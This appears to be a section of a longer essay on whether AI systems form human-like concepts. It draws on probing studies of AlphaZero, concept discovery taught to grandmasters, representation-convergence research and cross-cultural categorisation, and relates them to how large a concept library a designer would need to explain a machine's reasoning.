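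Even a system that had studied people might lack some of the concepts it needs. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guesses that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, basically rejects the hypothesis and expects machines to have fundamentally alien concepts, at least where it matters. In a less sweeping comment on the essay, Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in such a machine, but he expected much larger differences in concepts that involve a mind's own workings. His example was "easy to understand", a concept he thought a machine might lack because ease isn't part of the environment and the machine has nothing like effort. In that case the designer couldn't point to the concept of intelligibility and would have to define it with a library and a length limit.

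## Whether different minds and machines form the same concepts

Wentworth and Yudkowsky were guessing about future machines, but researchers can look for human concepts in existing ones. Finding them is most informative when the system has learned little from people, because a model trained on human writing may have copied its concepts from the text. The best-studied system that learned without human examples plays chess.

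### A chess player that never saw a human game

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, starts with the rules of chess and a neural network with random settings. It plays against itself, and training adjusts the network to predict who will win from a position and which moves will look best after a search through possible continuations. This made it stronger than the best human players. People invented chess and designed the network and the search, but nobody supplied the knowledge that a queen is worth more than a rook or that an exposed king is in danger.

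McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether AlphaZero had formed such concepts anyway. They defined a concept as a rule that gives every position a number. "Has both bishops" gives 1 or 0, while "mobility" scores how freely the pieces can move. Many of the rules came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose programmers had written down what matters in a position, and the researchers added 116 of their own. They calculated each concept for positions from a large database of games between people, then ran the same positions through AlphaZero and recorded the activity in each of the network's 20 main layers.

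To look for a concept *c* in a layer, they trained a probe, which is a simple formula that predicts the concept from the activities *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on:

*c* ≈ *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *b*

The researchers fitted the weights *w* and the constant *b* on up to 100,000 positions per concept. They penalised large weights, which left most weights at zero, so that the probe couldn't compute a complicated concept by itself. They tested it on 30,000 other positions and scored it with *r*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. They also trained probes on the raw board input and on the untrained network. If a concept was much easier to predict from the trained network than from either of these, training must have made it more accessible.

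Many concepts passed this test. According to the longer preprint of the study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), probes predicted Stockfish's overall assessment of a position with an *r*² above 0.75 and detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. Most of these concepts were hard to find until about step 32,000 of the million training steps, after which the probes' scores rose quickly.

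The clearest case of convergence is the values of the pieces, which people and AlphaZero worked out separately. Chess books count a knight or bishop as three pawns, a rook as five and a queen as nine. The researchers fitted a formula that predicted AlphaZero's estimate of who would win from only the difference in how many of each piece the two sides had. After 128,000 training steps, the formula's weights were close to the values in the books.

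Other concepts matched less well. Probes failed on some, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop, and a disproportionate share of the failures involved pawns. The penalty on weights may explain this, since there are more pawns on the board than any other kind of piece. Stockfish's assessment of threats became easier to find as AlphaZero improved, then harder in the strongest versions. Most of the patterns an automatic search found in the later layers remain unexplained. The human concepts seem to describe the earlier layers much better than the later ones.

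This is encouraging for a designer who hopes to point to concepts instead of describing them, but it isn't enough. A successful probe shows that the network contains accessible information, but as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, that information may only correlate with the concept. The number of labels is also discouraging. Each yes-or-no concept used at least about 50,000 positions, while in theory 20 well-chosen examples could pick out one concept from a million. However, a program did the labelling, and the researchers weren't trying to minimize the number.

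The choice of concepts probably favoured agreement too. Programmers put a concept into Stockfish because it helps win games and they can express it as a calculation. Words that chess commentators use, such as "brave" for a move or "old-fashioned" for an opening, would be a harder test.

### Different runs, different habits

Two learners can see the same things in a chess position and still develop different preferences. In the Ruy Lopez opening, many experts now consider two of Black's replies equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random settings. Two of the networks gave the Berlin Defence probabilities of 93 and 89 per cent, while the other two gave the alternative, a one-square pawn move, 89 and 86 per cent. All four had the same program, rules and goal, so chance differences early in training must have decided which reply each one adopted.

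The same can happen with concepts when two choices work about equally well. Mathematicians still disagree about whether 0 is a natural number, and arithmetic works either way. A system that worked out arithmetic on its own could settle on one convention while its readers use the other. The library would have to record that difference even though both the system and its readers fully understand the subject.

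AlphaZero also learned things in a different order from people. Before 1800, nearly all recorded games opened with the same move, and players gradually tried others. The entropy of the first move rose from 0.33 bits to 1.87 by the end of the twentieth century, equivalent to going from about one option to between three and four. AlphaZero began with all 20 possible first moves equally likely, at 4.32 bits, and narrowed them to the equivalent of about seven, at 2.86 bits. But it learned to count pieces before it learned about king safety, much as beginners do. Its order of learning is therefore some guide to which concepts people learn first, but a designer could not rely on it to shorten the list.

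### Concepts that grandmasters had to learn

The machine may also have concepts that no reader has. In her talk *Alignment and Interpretability* (2023), Been Kim pictures the vocabularies of people and machines as two overlapping circles, *H* and *M*. The selection bits in a known-concept library mark which part of *M* lies inside *H*. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in the part of *M* outside *H* and tried to teach them to people.

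They started from AlphaZero's own choices. Its search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. If a concept explains the preference, the concept should be more strongly present along the chosen line. So the researchers looked for a direction *v* in a layer of the network that satisfied

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at each step, where *z*⁺ is the layer's activity on the chosen line and *z*⁻ its activity on a rejected one. (For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.) Among the directions that met these conditions, they took the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to use few units.

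This method yields many directions that are useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. First, to check whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on the rest. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then kept only concepts that they could reconstruct more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of what remained. Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates survived both filters. Many of the rejected candidates may have applied to only one position, so their rejection doesn't show that people already had those concepts.

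Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts. Afterwards they studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
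| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51, or from 25 to 47 per cent. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Each grandmaster saw a different set of concepts and about four puzzles per concept at each stage, so the result for any single concept could easily be chance. The study also had no comparison group that studied unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues accept that the players may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general, and they call the study a proof of concept.

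The examples suggest where AlphaZero's concepts differ from people's. In one puzzle, AlphaZero provokes a small weakness near the enemy king and later gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop. Human players know both ideas, but they usually sacrifice a queen for an immediate gain, and here the benefit comes much later. Schut and colleagues suggest that people and AlphaZero differ in when they consider an idea relevant and how they combine it with others. For instance, AlphaZero puts less weight on the value of the pieces than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board.

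If that is right, a system could explain its plan entirely in concepts from the library and readers might still not understand why anyone would combine them. The researchers themselves could describe each move in ordinary chess terms but found it hard to say what united the examples of one concept. Showing examples worked at least partly for world champions, who can find a pattern in a handful of positions, but most readers of an engineering report would need more help.

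### Models trained on human pictures and text

Most evidence of convergence comes from models trained on material made by people. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, the claim that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They noticed that the representations of language models trained only on text and vision models trained only on pictures became more alike as the language models improved.

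Two models are alike in this sense if they place the same items close together. Each model turns a picture or its caption into a list of numbers, but we can't compare the lists directly, because the tenth number in one model has nothing to do with the tenth in the other. Instead, we compare each item's nearest neighbours. If the vision model's three nearest neighbours for a robin are a sparrow, a wren and a thrush, and the language model's are a sparrow, a thrush and a Christmas card, they share two out of three. Averaging this fraction over all the items gives a score called mutual nearest neighbours. For unrelated models, the expected score with *n* items and *k* neighbours each is *k*/(*n* − 1), or about 0.01 with 1,000 items and ten neighbours. The best score that Huh and colleagues reported between vision and language was 0.16, well above chance but far below 1. They left open whether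 the gap was due to noise or real disagreement.

Other measures compare the whole arrangement of items at once. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that such scores can rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. One reason is that using more numbers to represent each item increases chance resemblance between models. Centred kernel alignment, for example, is a popular measure that runs from 0 to 1. By a rough calculation from the paper's formula, two sets of random numbers for about 1,000 items would score 0.09 with 100 numbers per item and 0.5 with 1,000 numbers per item.

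Depth has a similar effect. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Models with 24 and 32 layers allow 768 comparisons, and the best of those will look impressive even if every match is due to chance. Larger models tend to have more layers and more numbers per layer, so both effects would make them appear to converge.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the pairs so that each picture went with the wrong caption. They recalculated the score many times, repeating the choice of the best layers each time, and counted only the part of the real score above a level that shuffled pairs rarely reach. After this correction, most of the convergence in measures of the whole arrangement disappeared. Items still had similar neighbours across models, but the distances between those neighbours did not match. Gröger and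 colleagues named this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the two groups of measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast hard to interpret.

Agreement about neighbours would help a designer find a concept but not its boundary. The estimate of 12 million bits for word meanings treated each meaning as a region of a certain width, and that width depends on distance. Two systems could both put "cottage" next to "bungalow" and still differ on whether a houseboat is a house. An explanation that depended on that boundary could then mislead readers even though the system had apparently found the right concept.

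In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues got a stronger result by translating between the embeddings of different language models without any matched pairs. Their method learns to convert one model's embeddings into a shared form and then into the other model's. It checks that the results look like the second model's usual embeddings, that converting back recovers the original, and that the relations between texts are preserved. For the best pairs of models, the translations had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct embeddings, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Nobody can read off a person's embeddings, and all of these models had learned from human text, so the result doesn't show that the method would work between a person and a machine. If it did, a designer could line up their concepts without labelling any.

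That shared origin could explain much of the agreement. People decide what to photograph, usually put it in the middle of the frame, and write captions about what they find interesting. Two models trained on such material could agree because both have learned what people notice. Gröger and colleagues report that earlier researchers have named the distribution of training data as one cause of convergence, along with scale and training goals. The two explanations are compatible, since human texts and photographs also record what the world is like. But a domain-restricted system would have none of this material, so its designer can't assume it would converge too.

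### Machines compared with people

Some studies compare models with people by asking both for judgements. In a popular task, a person sees three objects, such as a hammer, a spoon and a cat, and picks the odd one out. Martin Hebart and colleagues built a large collection of such choices covering 1,854 everyday objects. In 2025 Changde Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million choices from a language model and from a model that also handles images, then looked for a small set of features that would account for them. They found 66, many of which were easy to interpret, such as whether something is an animal or food. The resulting groups of objects resembled those that people form.

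People and language models agree less on finer distinctions. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people consider some members of a category more typical than others, so a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. In 2025, Chen Shani and colleagues compared language models with the results of classic experiments on typicality. The models sorted items into broad categories much as people do, but they captured typicality poorly. This matters for explanations because readers tend to think of a typical example. Someone who reads that a machine "moves like a bird" will imagine flying, so the comparison is wrong if a system used it to describe a machine that waddles like a penguin.

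These models were trained on a vast amount of text about hammers, birds and food, so the studies probably overstate how many everyday concepts a machine would form without people. The poor results are more informative for a designer, because if models trained on that much human text still miss some of the structure in people's categories, a restricted system would probably miss more.

### People compared with people

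Another test is to compare how human societies that had little contact have classified the same plants and animals. In 1928 the biologist Ernst Mayr collected birds in the Arfak Mountains of New Guinea and counted 137 species, for which the local people had 136 names. Villagers and biologists had evidently found nearly the same divisions independently. Bird species are easy to agree on because their members breed with one another and share many visible features, so one feature often predicts the rest. This is close to the redundancy condition for a natural latent.

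Agreement is weaker for larger groups. The Kalam, who also live in New Guinea, group bats with birds but exclude the cassowary, a large flightless bird. In English, "tree" covers oaks and pines, although an oak is more closely related to a strawberry plant than to a pine. The category is still useful to anyone who wants timber or shade. All of these classifiers had human eyes, so even Mayr's result doesn't show that a machine with other senses would initially separate the same 137 species.

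Languages differ even in how they name the parts of the human body, which all their speakers have in common. In a survey of 617 languages, Cecil Brown found 228 that use a single word for the hand and the arm, although the wrist joint separates them. Speakers of these languages can still tell a hand from an arm, so a missing word doesn't prove that they lack the concept.

In 1999 Barbara Malt and colleagues asked speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese to name 60 common containers, such as bottles and jars, and to sort them by similarity. The three groups divided the containers among their words quite differently but largely agreed about which ones were similar. A system could therefore match its readers' judgments of similarity and still draw the line between "jar" and "bottle" in a different place. Gröger and colleagues found the same gap between neighbours and distances, though the agreement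 on similarity seems to be much stronger in people.

Emotions give people less outside the mind to agree about. In 2019 Joshua Jackson and colleagues studied which emotions share a word in 2,474 languages. Persian, for example, has a word that covers both grief and regret, while a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, has one for grief and anxiety. The patterns varied widely between language families, though neighbouring families tended to be more alike. But in all the families, languages generally kept pleasant emotions apart from unpleasant ones, and calm ones from intense ones.

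Kim gives the example of *jeong*, a Korean word for a feeling stronger than liking and weaker than love, which is never romantic and takes time to grow. She says she would have to tell an audience a great deal about Korean culture before they truly understood it. A person who has never heard the word can at least draw on friendship, family and habit. A domain-restricted system would have to get those concepts from the library too.

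### Which concepts a restricted system would share

The evidence suggests that concepts can be roughly grouped by what keeps them stable. No study has sorted a reader's whole vocabulary this way, so the table is a judgement based on the cases above.

| What the concept depends on | Examples | Would a system form it without data about people? | Which readers need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical regularities | Iron, temperature, a species of bird | Probably, if it observes them | Engineers and lay readers |
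| Mathematical structure | Prime, symmetry | Probably, if it finds them useful | All, but mathematicians most |
| Bodies and senses | Red, chair, loud | Only if it knows about human bodies | Engineers and lay readers |
| Agreement between people | Felony, Tuesday | No | Mostly lay readers |

A chair shows why the third row is separate from the first. A system with a camera could recognise the shape of an office chair, but a deckchair, a throne and a beanbag have little shape in common. They belong together because people sit on them, and sitting depends on where human legs bend. Colours have a physical side too, but the studies of colour terms showed that their boundaries depend on human eyes and on what people need to talk about.

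Even complete knowledge of physics and anatomy would not be enough to form the concepts in the fourth row. For example, nothing in the sky distinguishes Tuesday from Wednesday. In the United States, a felony is generally a crime that can bring more than a year in prison. England and Wales abolished the category in 1967, which did not change the physical acts involved in a crime such as burglary.

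Many concepts belong in more than one row. The definition of "prime" is partly a convention, and many mathematicians once counted 1 as a prime. They stopped largely because unique factorisation would otherwise need an exception, since 6 could be 2 × 3 or 1 × 2 × 3. A system that favoured short theorems might exclude 1 for the same reason, but that preference wouldn't help it guess whether its readers start the natural numbers at 0 or 1.

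Mathematicians therefore gain most from convergence, since their technical concepts fall mainly in the second row. An engineer's library would shrink less than a mathematician's, which fell to about a quarter of its size in the same calculation. Marking the engineer's 8,000 technical concepts would take about 48,000 bits, but describing the 7,000 general words would still take 2.1 million, so the library would shrink only from 4.5 million bits to a little over 2.1 million.

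Even that assumes that technical concepts don't depend on bodies or agreements, and in engineering some do. Committees chose the voltage of a wall socket and the thread spacing of a standard bolt, within limits set by physics. Other choices might have worked about as well, so a system that designed bolts from first principles would have no way to determine which thread its readers had in their toolboxes.
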